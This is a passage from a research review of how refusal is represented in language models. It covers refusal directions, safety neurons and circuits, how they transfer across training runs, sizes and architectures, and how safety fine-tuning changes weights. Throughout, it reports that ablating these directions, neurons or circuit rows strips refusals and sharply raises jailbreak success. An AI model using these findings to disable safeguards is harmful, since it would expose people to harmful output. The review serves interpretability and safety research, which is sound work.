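The second row comes from only one dataset, where models from different seeds scored 0.814. The models in this row started with the same weights and saw the data in the same order, yet they were barely more alike than models from different seeds. Rounding differences on the GPUs made their weights diverge from the first step. Publishing the seed therefore isn't enough to reproduce a model's weaknesses. Among models trained on the same data, the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs.

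These correlations may understate how much the runs differ, because some prompts are hard for every model. When Chang and colleagues removed the average effects of each template and each harmful request, the gap in correlation between models that shared a pretraining run and models that didn't grew from 0.210 to 0.525 on the prompts where this was possible. The automatic judge missed many refusals, so its average non-refusal rate was 53%, compared with 28% after a correction based on human labels. Human labels for four of the models still showed the gap.

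### The same refusal direction, rotated

Chang and colleagues also examined the internals of 12 models, made from three pretraining runs on the same dataset, each followed by safety training in four different orders. Ablating each model's own refusal direction raised the average non-refusal rate on plain harmful requests from 26% to 94%. The refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.947 between models from the same pretraining run and −0.02 between models from different runs, which is what unrelated directions would give.

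They then ablated borrowed directions. The table gives the average effect as a share of the effect of ablating the model's own direction.

| Direction ablated | Share of the effect |
|---|---|
| from a model with the same pretraining run | 1.01 |
| from another pretraining run, as it stands | 0.00 |
| from another run, after a fitted rotation | 0.90 |
| from another run, after a rotation fitted on mismatched prompts | 0.04 |

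The rotation came from pairing the two models' activations on the same ordinary and harmful instructions. A rotation can't create a refusal direction, so the direction taken from the other model must have carried the relevant information. It is uncertain how general the correspondence is. About half of the paired activations came from the fixed text that marks turns in a chat. Without those activations, the rotated direction aligned much less well with the directions in models from one pretraining run. Good alignment also didn't guarantee a large effect. Chang and colleagues conclude only that the direction can be transported between models, not that the models share the same direction.

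In another experiment, they adjusted the strength of a model's refusal direction on each prompt to match its relative strength in a model from another run. This moved the model's pattern of failures about halfway towards the other model's, measured against the similarity of two models from the same run. So in both runs, refusal seems to depend on the strength of a direction, but the same prompts produce different strengths. This fits the weak form of universality. The experiments didn't test the strong form, because they didn't trace which heads and neurons write the direction in each run.

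### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have compared refusal heads or neurons across pretraining runs. The models that Chang and colleagues released would make the experiment practical at one billion parameters. At seven billion parameters, each pretraining run takes about 15,000 GPU-hours, according to a figure they cite.

The experiment would begin by matching heads and neurons one to one between two runs, using only ordinary text so that refusal doesn't influence the matching. Researchers would then search each model for its refusal components several times with different prompts. The overlap between repeated searches of one model would serve as the ceiling for overlap between models, and the overlap with masks for an unrelated task would serve as the floor. Comparing models that share a pretraining run would show how much safety training alone contributes to any difference.

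Studies should test causal effects as well as measure overlap. One test would take the refusal heads found in run A, ablate their matched counterparts in run B, and compare the loss of refusals with that from ablating B's own refusal heads and from ablating random heads in the same layers. If ablating the counterparts reduced refusals nearly as much as ablating B's own heads, with little damage to ordinary tasks, that would support the strong form of the claim for refusal. If only ablating B's own heads had this effect, each new pretraining run would need its own search for refusal heads, even if a rotated refusal direction still transferred between runs.

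## Circuits over pretraining time, model size and model family

Developers more often continue a training run, or use the same recipe to build a larger model, than start again from a new seed. The main study of both cases is *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024). They used the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data and have 154 saved checkpoints each, spread over 300 billion tokens of pretraining. They searched for circuits in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and measured only behaviour in larger models of up to 12 billion.

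### Four simple tasks over 300 billion tokens

None of the four tasks concerns safety. Pythia models are base models without any refusal training, and each task tests only how the model continues a short text:

| Task | Prompt | Right continuation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary | 70 |
| Pronouns | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | he | 70 |
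| Years | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | any number above 32 | 200 |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | are | 200 |

Each prompt has a corrupted version that calls for a different answer. In the names task, for example, Mary gives the drink instead of John. Tigges and colleagues scored each connection between two components by estimating how much the model's output would change if that connection carried its value from the corrupted prompt. They then looked for the smallest set of top-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance while every other connection carried corrupted values. They limited each circuit to 5% of the connections.

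With the 80% threshold, a circuit can omit components responsible for up to a fifth of the performance, and a component near the cut-off can drop out at the next checkpoint even if its role hasn't changed.

Model size made little difference to when abilities appeared. In most models, induction heads, which continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, within the first 3% of training. The two largest models learned to produce the right name no faster than the 160-million-parameter model.

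### The same method with different heads

After that, individual heads kept changing function. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Head 9 of layer 5 was the main successor head, which raises the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this ability towards the end of training, just as head 0 of layer 11 became better at it. Performance on the tasks stayed steady throughout. These observations come from tests of what each head does, so they are better evidence of real change than a circuit search that returns a different circuit each time.

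Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the method of solving the names task had changed. At the end of training, the circuit worked in three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that one name has already appeared. In larger models, duplicate-token heads help with this.
2. S-inhibition heads use that information to steer the name movers away from the repeated name.
3. Name-mover heads copy the other name to the output, while copy-suppression heads make the repeated name less likely.

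For each step, they calculated

share explained = (effect of ablating the expected heads) / (effect of ablating all heads that could act at that step)

The share was above 70% for the last step and generally above 50% for the others. It stayed roughly level after the circuit had formed, in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Heads were classified again at each checkpoint, so the share stays high when one name mover replaces another. The share is therefore a good test of functional stability, at least for the part of the computation that the three steps describe. At the first two steps, heads that fit none of the descriptions can account for a large part of the effect, and the share wouldn't reflect a change in how those heads work.

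The comparison of whole circuits is harder to interpret. Tigges and colleagues measured the Jaccard overlap between the heads and feed-forward layers in each checkpoint's circuit and those in earlier ones. They found that larger models had more stable circuits with fewer sudden changes, although the pronoun circuit still shifted considerably late in training. Components entered and left the circuits at every checkpoint, but the overlap with the final circuit gradually rose.

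Circuits could appear to change more smoothly in larger models partly because they contain more components. Replacing one component in a circuit of 10 reduces the overlap to 9/11, or 0.82, but replacing one in a circuit of 100 reduces it only to 99/101, or 0.98. Part of the apparent turnover may also be noise in the search, since two of the tasks had only 70 examples. The comparison has no baseline from repeated searches of a single checkpoint, which would help measure that noise.

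Circuits tended to be bigger in bigger models. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for names and for verb agreement, and 0.9 for years. With only six Pythia sizes in this range, a correlation must reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and only the one for years does. Tigges and colleagues observe that larger models have more heads with the same role, and that the heads don't seem to be more specialized.

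### Longer training runs and the final stage

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) examines verb agreement in Pythia more closely. It reports that in the one-billion-parameter model, two heads in layer 15 were at first responsible for nearly all of the verb agreement. By step 18,000 of 143,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so to the end. None of the models examined had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at the end. A search at step 2,000 would therefore have given a misleading list of leading heads, but in the one-billion-parameter model, a search at any point from step 18,000 onward should have found the same top head.

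Three hundred billion tokens is a short run by current standards. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports less reassuring results for OLMo 2 1B, an open model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. From 9 billion tokens to the end of the main training stage, the names circuit had a necessity score of 50 to 70%, meaning that much of the model's performance depended on it. Training then ended with about 51 billion tokens of selected data and a falling learning rate. Necessity was only 9 to 13% in the two versions of this final stage that the study tested.

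So a stage that added little more than 1% to the training data changed the circuit's importance more than the trillions of tokens before it. Accuracy on the names task also changed considerably during training, so the model may have learned to do the task better in some other way. The search may also have worked less well on the final model. For a multiple-choice task about colours, ablating the largest circuit tested cut the final models' accuracy from 93–98% to 28–30%, but ablating random components of equal capacity cut it to 38–63%. With a smaller circuit, ablating random components reduced accuracy as much as ablating the circuit did.

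This matters for safety because refusal training comes after pretraining. A list of important attention heads made during the main stage of pretraining may already be out of date when safety training begins.

### Safety neurons in models of 2 to 32 billion parameters

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* makes the broadest comparison of refusal across model sizes, covering ten vision-language models from six families. A "neuron" here is one coordinate of an attention layer's output or of either of two internal branches of a feed-forward layer. A linear probe first narrows about a million neurons to roughly 2,000 candidates. The researchers then test the 500 highest-ranked by setting each to its average value on harmless requests and measuring whether the model becomes less likely to begin its reply with a refusal.

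They found 48 to 130 safety neurons for text per model, averaging 88, or about 0.01% of the total. Ablating them lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out requests from the same sources, and by 2 to 21 points on requests from another dataset. Accuracy on the broad knowledge test MMLU changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested. In five models of 2 to 31 billion parameters, most of the neurons were in the middle layers, in the gating branch of the feed-forward layer.

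Larger models didn't have more safety neurons, which the researchers take as a sign that safety training matters more than size. This is hard to judge because the search tests 500 candidates per round whether the model has 2 billion or 32 billion parameters, so it covers a much smaller share of the larger model.

The table compares three sizes of Qwen3-VL. The number of neurons searched is calculated from the models' published dimensions, and the refusal figures are for the separate dataset. The last column is the drop in refusals, as judged by GPT-4o, divided by the drop in stock refusal phrases. A value near 1 means the model changed its decision, and a value near 0 means it mainly changed its wording.

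| Model | Neurons searched | Safety neurons | Share | Refusals lost (points) | Judged loss / phrase loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 0.40 million | 48 | 0.012% | 21.0 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 1.03 million | 92 | 0.009% | 7.5 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 3.60 million | 73 | 0.002% | 4.5 | 0.16 |

The number of safety neurons seems almost unrelated to model size, but their share falls sixfold from the smallest model to the largest. Their role also seems to change. Ablating them mostly removes the decision to refuse in the 2B model, but in the 32B model it mostly removes the usual refusal wording, much like ablating the fifty neurons that Liu and colleagues found in Qwen3 4B. This may be because larger models spread the decision over more components, as Pythia seems to do with its heads.

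Other results in the same study make me-too generalizations from this family unwise.

Averaged over eight conditions with and without images, ablation reduced refusal on a second set of harmful requests by 87 points in the 2B model, 11 in the 8B model and 27 in the 32B model, so the effect doesn't fall steadily with size. In InternVL3.5, the ratio of judged to phrase-based loss fell between the 8B and 14B models on one dataset and rose on the other. For Gemma 4 31B, the ratio was 0.09 on one dataset and 0.97 on the other, so the answer to whether its neurons control wording or decisions depends on the dataset.

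### Backup neurons

The researchers searched each model in three rounds to catch backup neurons as well. They found only 38 to 78% of the eventual total in the first round. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, for example, they found 76 neurons in the first round, 22 in the second and 7 in the third.

Some of the neurons found in later rounds may be ordinary safety neurons that the first round never tested, rather than backups. The search excludes the 76 neurons it has already confirmed, which makes room among the next 500 candidates for 76 neurons that narrowly missed the first cut. Testing the later neurons in the intact model would distinguish the two, since a true backup should have little effect while the main neurons are active.

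A single search gives an incomplete list of neurons, and three rounds may not complete it. The three rounds found 64, 29 and 30 neurons in Gemma 4 31B and 50, 10 and 13 in Qwen3-VL 32B, the two largest models in the study. In both models, the third round found more than the second. A developer who froze only the neurons from the first round would have left many others free to change.

### Llama, Qwen and Gemma

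Models of similar size can also differ by family. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which the circuit for the same task varied with architecture and scale. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusal in Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They first gave all three models the same extra training to refuse unsafe questions and questions without a knowable answer. They then computed the direction common to the two kinds of refusal and ranked attention heads by how much each wrote along it.

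In Llama and Qwen, the five leading heads were all in the last fifth of the network. In Gemma, they were between 12% and 60% of the way through. In all three models, ablating these five heads weakened the signal along the direction more than ablating random heads did. But this measures the signal, not refusals, and Son and colleagues say that the heads aren't a complete causal circuit. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were most closely aligned 25 to 50% of the way through each network. The late heads in Llama and Qwen therefore come after refusal has become visible in the residual stream, and may mostly reinforce it or help turn it into words.

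With one model per family, the experiment also can't separate the effect of the family from that of the particular training run. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* showed that head behaviour varies between seeds even within one architecture. However, Liu and colleagues' ablation had no effect on Gemma 2 9B, which is a second hint that this model is different.

### Refusal in models without attention

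Changing the architecture is a stronger test. State-space models have no attention heads and instead carry information forward in a running state, which they update at every token. If refusal depended on attention heads as such, these models would need a quite different way to refuse.

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) used a fitted rotation to map the refusal direction from Llama 3.1 8B into three other models: Falcon-Mamba, a pure state-space model; RWKV-6, which uses another kind of recurrence; and Zamba2, which combines state-space blocks with attention. The table shows attack success after removing either the mapped direction or a random direction mapped the same way.

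| Model and site | Intact | Mapped direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, block output | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6, recurrent output | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In Falcon-Mamba, removing the borrowed direction worked as well as removing the model's own, which raised attack success to 41.5%. The RWKV-6 result is weaker because removing a random direction produced much of the effect, and the effect at Zamba2's attention output is too small to be decisive.

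Bosco and Srinivasan's argument that the models must share a refusal direction, because a rotation can't invent one, is a little too strong. A rotation can turn any one direction into any other, and they fitted theirs on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. If the difference between the two groups is prominent in both models, the fit will tend to align those differences, even if the models represent individual requests quite differently. Their best answer to this objection is a test on kinds of harm left out of the fitting. A classifier carried over from Llama had almost the same accuracy on each omitted category as Falcon-Mamba's own classifier, including the categories that were hard for both. Fitting the rotation on harmless text alone would be a stricter test.

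The useful place to measure the direction did depend on the architecture. A direction computed from a layer's new output, before it is added to the residual stream, could strengthen refusal. That output comes from the state-space block in Falcon-Mamba and from attention in Llama and Mistral. At the strengths tested, a direction computed from the accumulated stream usually produced broken text instead. Where in the layer the direction was then added made little difference.

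Cristofano (2026) reports in *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* that changes that weaken refusal in one model also weaken it when transferred to another, across eight pairs of models.

### What "the same" means when the parts differ in number

Llama 3 8B has 1,024 attention heads, Qwen2.5 7B has 784, Gemma 2 9B has 672 and Falcon-Mamba has none. A mask for one of these models can't be applied to another, so strict component stability is undefined across them. Researchers have to use a looser definition of "same", and whether a circuit counts as stable can depend on which definition they choose. In Qwen3-VL, the number of safety neurons is of the same order at 2 and 32 billion parameters, but their share of the network and their effect on refusal are not.

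Matching components by role is more informative. Tigges and colleagues could recognize a name mover in any Pythia model because they had a test for what a name mover does. Refusal has no equally precise list of roles, and the difference between Gemma and the other two families suggests that depth is a poor substitute. A more direct method would be to match neurons in a small and a large model by their activity and then ablate the counterparts, the same experiment that could compare two pretraining runs.

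The refusal direction generalizes across models better than any set of components because it doesn't require the components of different models to correspond. But it is less useful to a developer, because knowing that a larger model has such a direction doesn't identify which weights to freeze.

Evidence becomes scarce as models grow. Tigges and colleagues studied circuits in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and the work on safety neurons covered models of up to 32 billion. Arditi and colleagues tested the refusal direction in models of up to 72 billion. Qi and colleagues found that noise had about the same effect on Llama 3 70B as on the 8B version, but they fixed the share of weights in advance, so the result doesn't show that refusal needs the same share at both sizes. Open-weight models now reach hundreds of billions of parameters, but none of these studies searched a model that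 large for the heads or neurons behind refusal.

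## How safety training builds on structure in the pretrained model

Base models sometimes refuse requests even though they haven't been trained to. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for chat models. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the same activation direction controlled refusal before and after chat training. If safety training generally strengthens existing components, a researcher could find them in a base model and expect to find them in every chat model made from it.

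These early refusals may imitate chatbot transcripts, which recent pretraining data can include. LLaMA 1 7B, whose data predate ChatGPT, didn't follow the pattern of the other two models. But Pythia 12B, whose data also predate ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt was formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. When Kissane and colleagues added a description of a helpful, polite assistant to the prompt, Pythia refused all of them, though many of these refusals were only statements that it couldn't do the task. A base model's refusal rate therefore depends heavily on how closely the prompt resembles a chat.

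### Learning a mask for refusal

*SafeEvo* searches for the components behind such refusals in Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Each feed-forward layer in these models has three matrices instead of two:

f = W_down[φ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)]

Here φ is a non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In the paper, a "neuron" is one row of any of these matrices, together with that row's output. Llama 3 8B has 1,048,576 such rows.

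The search leaves the model's weights unchanged and gives every row i a trainable number qᵢ. With s(q) = 1/(1 + e^−q), which lies between 0 and 1, a row belongs to the circuit C when s(qᵢ) is above 0.5. A hard cut-off like this has no useful gradient. The researchers therefore run the model with rows fully on or off, but calculate gradients as if each row had been scaled by s(qᵢ). Training then lowers

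L = L_refuse(C) + L_comply(rest) + 0.05 × (sum over matrices of the average s(q))

For the first term, only the rows in C are active, and the loss is high if a recorded refusal is improbable. For the second, only the remaining rows are active, and the loss is high if a harmful answer to the same request is improbable. The third term favours small circuits. Putting every row in C would satisfy the first term but leave no active rows to produce the harmful answer for the second, so the search has to divide the rows between refusing and answering.

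Every row starts in the circuit, with q = 0.2. The recorded searches used 100 harmful requests and stopped after 50 updates, enough to move each q by roughly 0.5. For the removal experiment, the researchers selected the rows with the highest q, which came to 10,376 in Llama, 9,972 in Qwen and 7,677 in Mistral. The lowest q among the selected rows was 0.47 to 0.50, well above the cut-off of 0 used during the search. The researchers therefore seem to have chosen the circuit's size themselves, so its sparsity isn't a finding about the model.

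### Refusal with the rest switched off

The first test used harmful requests from BeaverTails, a dataset that played no part in the search. The table gives refusal rates.

| Model | Circuit density | Intact | Circuit alone | Circuit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.74% | 48.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80% | 35.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.75% | 15.6% | 100% | 0% |

This is better evidence of sufficiency than the zero attack success rate in *SafeSeek*, because a model that writes noise wouldn't count as refusing. The circuits aren't acting entirely alone, though, since all the attention heads stay on. Every request in the search was harmful, so the search didn't penalize circuits that refuse everything, and the researchers didn't test the isolated circuits on harmless requests.

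Choosing among a million rows is also a kind of training. The Llama circuit refuses twice as often as the model it came from, perhaps because the other rows suppressed refusals, or perhaps because the search combined rows that normally do something else into a circuit that refuses. A useful control would be to run the same search for a reply that no base model gives, such as answering every harmful request with a soup recipe. If 0.8% of the rows were enough for that too, the isolation result would be weak evidence about refusal.

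The removal test used 159 requests from HarmBench, and a classifier called Llama Guard classified the replies as harmful or not. As a control, the test was repeated with random sets of rows, each with the same number of rows in every matrix as the circuit.

| Model | Measure | Intact | Circuit removed | Random rows removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | refusals | 55.4% | 0% | 37.7% |
| | attack success | 48.4% | 91.2% | 49.1% |
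| Qwen2.5 7B | refusals | 61.0% | 0.6% | 22.6% |
| | attack success | 32.7% | 88.7% | 64.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | refusals | 35.9% | 0.6% | 42.1% |
| | attack success | 42.1% | 88.1% | 35.2% |

The Llama result is convincing because removing random rows barely changed attack success, while removing the circuit nearly doubled it. The high rates also suggest that the damaged model could still write recognizably harmful answers. In Qwen, however, removing the circuit raised attack success by 56 points, and removing random rows raised it by 31. The researchers tried only one random set per model, so it is hard to tell how typical that is. The Mistral test used the instruction-tuned version, so it isn't evidence about base models. The causal evidence for refusal circuits in base models is therefore clear only for Llama and doubtful for Qwen.

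### Twenty checkpoints of safety training

The researchers next used supervised fine-tuning to train the Llama base model to refuse, then searched for the circuit at successive checkpoints. Each search started from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint. They also ran several independent searches at a single checkpoint. The last column of the table converts each Jaccard overlap J into 2J/(1 + J), which, for circuits of equal size, is the share of one circuit that also appears in the other.

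| Circuits compared | Jaccard overlap | Share in common |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent checkpoints, start of training | 0.98 | 99% |
| Adjacent checkpoints, after 20 checkpoints | 0.78 | 88% |
| Base model and later checkpoints | about 0.60 | 75% |
| Independent searches, same checkpoint | 0.26 | 41% |
| Random sets with 0.74% density | 0.004 | 0.7% |

An overlap of 0.26 is about 70 times the chance level, p/(2 − p) for density p, if the selected rows are spread evenly across layers. If the circuits are concentrated in a quarter of the layers, the density there is four times as high and 0.26 is only about 17 times chance. The 0.74% density used here is also uncertain. Llama's 10,376 rows are 0.99% of the candidates, so 0.74% may be a share of weights instead. Using 0.99% lowers the multiple from 70 to 52. Under any of these assumptions, the independent searches overlap far more than random sets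 would, though most of the rows they select are not shared.

*SafeEvo* concludes that a model has several valid refusal circuits and that they drift gradually during training. The independent searches partly support the first claim. But if they were as short as the recorded searches, some of the disagreement between their results may be because they hadn't converged.

The evidence for gradual drift is weaker because each search starts from the circuit found by the previous one. If that circuit still produces refusals after a little more training, the loss is already low and the search will probably change it little. High overlap between successive circuits then shows functional stability, meaning that the old circuit still works, but not that a fresh search would have picked the same rows. The same procedure could also create false drift. Each search adds some noise that carries over to the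 next, so the circuit could move away from the original even if the model's weights never changed.

*SafeEvo* does not report two controls that would separate the effect of safety training from variation in the search itself. The first is to repeat the chain of searches on an unchanged model and measure how far the circuit moves. The second is to run fresh searches before and after safety training and compare them with each other. If those also overlapped by 0.26, the method would have detected no movement.

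### Confining safety training to the circuit

If refusal already has a location, safety training might do less damage by staying inside it. *SafeEvo* tests this with a method called Safety Circuit Alignment. It trains a LoRA update BA on top of each frozen matrix W and multiplies the update by the circuit's mask M:

W′ = W + MBA

M is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones, so only rows in the circuit change. The attention layers do not change. The table shows attack success on HarmBench after supervised fine-tuning on refusals. The last two columns are averages over four training seeds.

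| Model | Before | Ordinary LoRA | Random rows only | Circuit rows only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50.3% | 17.0% | 20.3% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.0% | 0.6% | 19.8% | 11.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 39.6% | 0.6% | 12.6% | 5.4% |

Training the circuit worked better than training random rows in all three models. In 18 further random runs on Llama, the best result (11.3%) was still worse than the worst circuit run (8.8%). So the mask picks out rows that are unusually good for teaching refusal. But training random rows achieved about 60 to 80% of the same reduction, so safety training can teach refusal using almost any small set of rows. It may not use the circuit found beforehand unless it is constrained to.

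Ordinary LoRA made the models refuse many more harmless requests, with refusal rates of 18.8% in Llama, 28.4% in Qwen and 7.6% in Mistral. Training only the circuit kept these rates at 1.6%, 6.8% and 5.6%. Training random rows gave similar rates of 2.8%, 5.6% and 5.2%, so the benefit seems to come from changing few rows rather than from which rows are changed. In Llama, however, circuit training protected less well against harmful requests worded to resemble harmless ones. It lowered attack success only from 64.5% to 62.0%, while ordinary LoRA lowered it to 50.5%.

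The researchers repeated the comparison with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. With DPO, training the circuit gave the lowest attack success in both Llama and Mistral. In Qwen, every method reached zero attack success on HarmBench, but training the circuit raised refusals of harmless requests to 17.6%, versus 8.0% for training random rows. *SafeEvo* reports 63% less harmfulness than with ordinary LoRA on average across models and training methods, but ordinary LoRA did better in two of the models in the table.

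### Neurons that recognize harm without causing refusal

A study of 16 models seems to contradict the idea that base models contain working refusal circuits. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, looked for neurons in the ordinary sense, the hidden units of feed-forward layers. For each neuron j they recorded the activation a_j at the last token of the prompt and calculated

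δ_j = (average a_j on harmful prompts) − (average a_j on harmless prompts)

They excluded neurons that are highly active on almost any prompt, then took the 0.1% with the largest differences, positive or negative, and set them to zero. The method, contrastive neuron attribution, needs no gradients, and in the experiment below it used eight prompts of each kind. The table gives refusal rates on about 100 harmful requests, with refusals detected by keywords.

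| Model | Chat, intact | Chat, ablated | Base, intact | Base, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.4% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.6% | 26.3% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.9% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.7% | 12.1% | 12.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 97.0% | 26.3% | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 92.9% | 34.3% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.8% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 16.2% |
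| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.7% | 5.1% | 35.4% | 21.2% |

Herring and colleagues conclude that steering these neurons in base models changes only the content of the text. When they asked the 1B base model how to pick a lock, it repeated the question. With the neurons turned off, it described lock picking as a skill, and with their activations doubled, it began to explain how to open a padlock. Doubling the activations made the 1B chat model refuse more firmly but never made a base model refuse.

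The ablation figures don't support a flat claim that ablation has no effect on the base models. Most of these models refused so rarely that there was little to remove. Refusals fell in seven of the eight, and in the two largest models they fell by 9 and 14 points, more than sampling noise alone would usually produce. These are the biggest drops among the base models, so they could still be partly luck.

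The effect on chat models may be partly a change of wording. When a judge model scored how harmful the replies were, ablation raised the scores by an average of 6% for Llama and 31% for Qwen. These increases are modest compared with the fall in stock refusal phrases, particularly for Llama. The result is similar to that for the fifty neurons in Qwen3 4B that mainly affected how the model phrased its refusals.

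Herring and colleagues also compared the 200 most responsive neurons in matching base and chat models. Llama 3.2 1B kept 17 of them, or 8.5%, and Qwen2.5 3B kept 28, or 14%. They infer that fine-tuning replaces the neurons but preserves the layers where they sit, since most were in the last few layers both before and after. But the overlap is well above chance, which would produce about one shared neuron in Llama and fewer than one in Qwen, given how many sit in the last three layers. The comparison also has no baseline from repeated searches of the same model, and with eight prompts per group, such searches might disagree a good deal. Neurons for naming capital cities and for verb agreement were concentrated in the late layers just as heavily, so this concentration isn't specific to refusal.

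### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies mostly test different things. Herring and colleagues chose neurons that react to harmful requests. *SafeEvo* chose rows that make a refusal likely when present and a harmful answer likely when removed. A neuron can meet the first condition and fail the second, just as most attention heads in Llama 2 carry information about harmfulness but only some matter much for refusal. The sets also differ in size. In an 8B Llama, *SafeEvo* removed 10,376 rows, while 0.1% of the hidden units is about 460.

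The prompts differed as well. *SafeEvo* used each model's chat format, and the Qwen2.5 7B base model refused 61% of the HarmBench requests. In Herring and colleagues' experiments, the same model refused 20% of requests from a different list. The base model replies they quote read like continuations of a bare question, not an assistant's answers. When a model isn't responding as an assistant, it refuses few requests, so ablation has few refusals to remove and can't reveal much about what produces them.

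Both results are consistent with a base model that can recognize harmful requests and write refusals, but only loosely connects the two until safety training. This is a guess, since neither study examined the connection. Repeating the contrastive ablation on base models in a chat format would be an easy first check.

Comparisons of refusal directions support the same conclusion. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found very little similarity between the refusal directions of the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In the chat model, ablating its own direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but ablating the base model's direction cut them only to 95%. The base model refused just 21% of those requests, so its direction may mostly reflect their subject matter. The base direction did transfer to some extent, since adding it to a version with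 only supervised fine-tuning made that version refuse 85% of harmless requests.

Conversely, Kissane and colleagues used a direction from a chat model to both cause and prevent refusals in its base model. The base model must therefore already contain components that respond to this direction, even if harmful requests seldom activate it strongly. Consistent with this, *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) rebuilt a Gemma chat model's refusal direction from features learned on the base model. The rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original, compared with 0.98 when the features came from further training on chat data.

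### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

Subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows more directly where training acts. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this for public models in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, counting a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning and preference training had changed roughly 5 to 30% of the weights, while supervised fine-tuning had changed 85 to 94%.

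The changed weights were spread over nearly every layer and matrix, and the changes to each matrix had almost full rank. The share of weights that changed depended mainly on how close the training text was to what the model would already write, rather than on whether the training was supervised or used reinforcement learning. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged in one case, while DPO on unfamiliar text left about 7% unchanged.

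To compare seeds, Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO twice on the same 8B model. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights, and 60.5% of those changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. The Jaccard overlap was 0.43, compared with 0.22 by chance. These results aren't comparable with the figure of 70 times chance in *SafeEvo*, because sets this large can share at most 2.7 times the chance amount.

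They also repeated the training from the same model on the same data, with all weights outside the mask frozen. The resulting model matched the fully trained one on 94% of the weights with DPO and scored slightly better on tests. This resembles a winning ticket, but the mask came from a completed run on the same data, so it contained information about that run's final weights.

These results don't identify the weights that matter for safety, because training can change weights that don't affect refusal and leave unchanged some that refusal depends on. The training data in these runs were also mostly about mathematics, code and general helpfulness.

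### How much of the sparsity is rounding

The number format is a large part of the reason so few weights change. Developers usually run models in bfloat16, which stores a number in 16 bits with two to three significant digits. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. A weight that starts on one of these values has to move by half that distance, 0.00006, before it rounds to the next. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one update moves a weight by about 0.000003, so the stored value changes only after about 20 updates in the same direction.

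In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) studied five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the stored values didn't change. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran the same training in bfloat16 and in the more precise float32. The models performed identically, but the float32 updates had no sparsity.

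In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation. They point out that a fixed tolerance of 0.00001 is unreliable because the gaps between bfloat16 values are smaller for smaller weights. With an exact test, reinforcement learning left 36 to 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 to 19% unchanged. They also compared which weights changed in one layer across five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. The pairwise overlaps were 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 by chance. Because the software keeps a float32 copy of the weights in which small updates add up, they attribute the pattern to a consistent bias toward changing certain regions of the model, which rounding only makes more visible.

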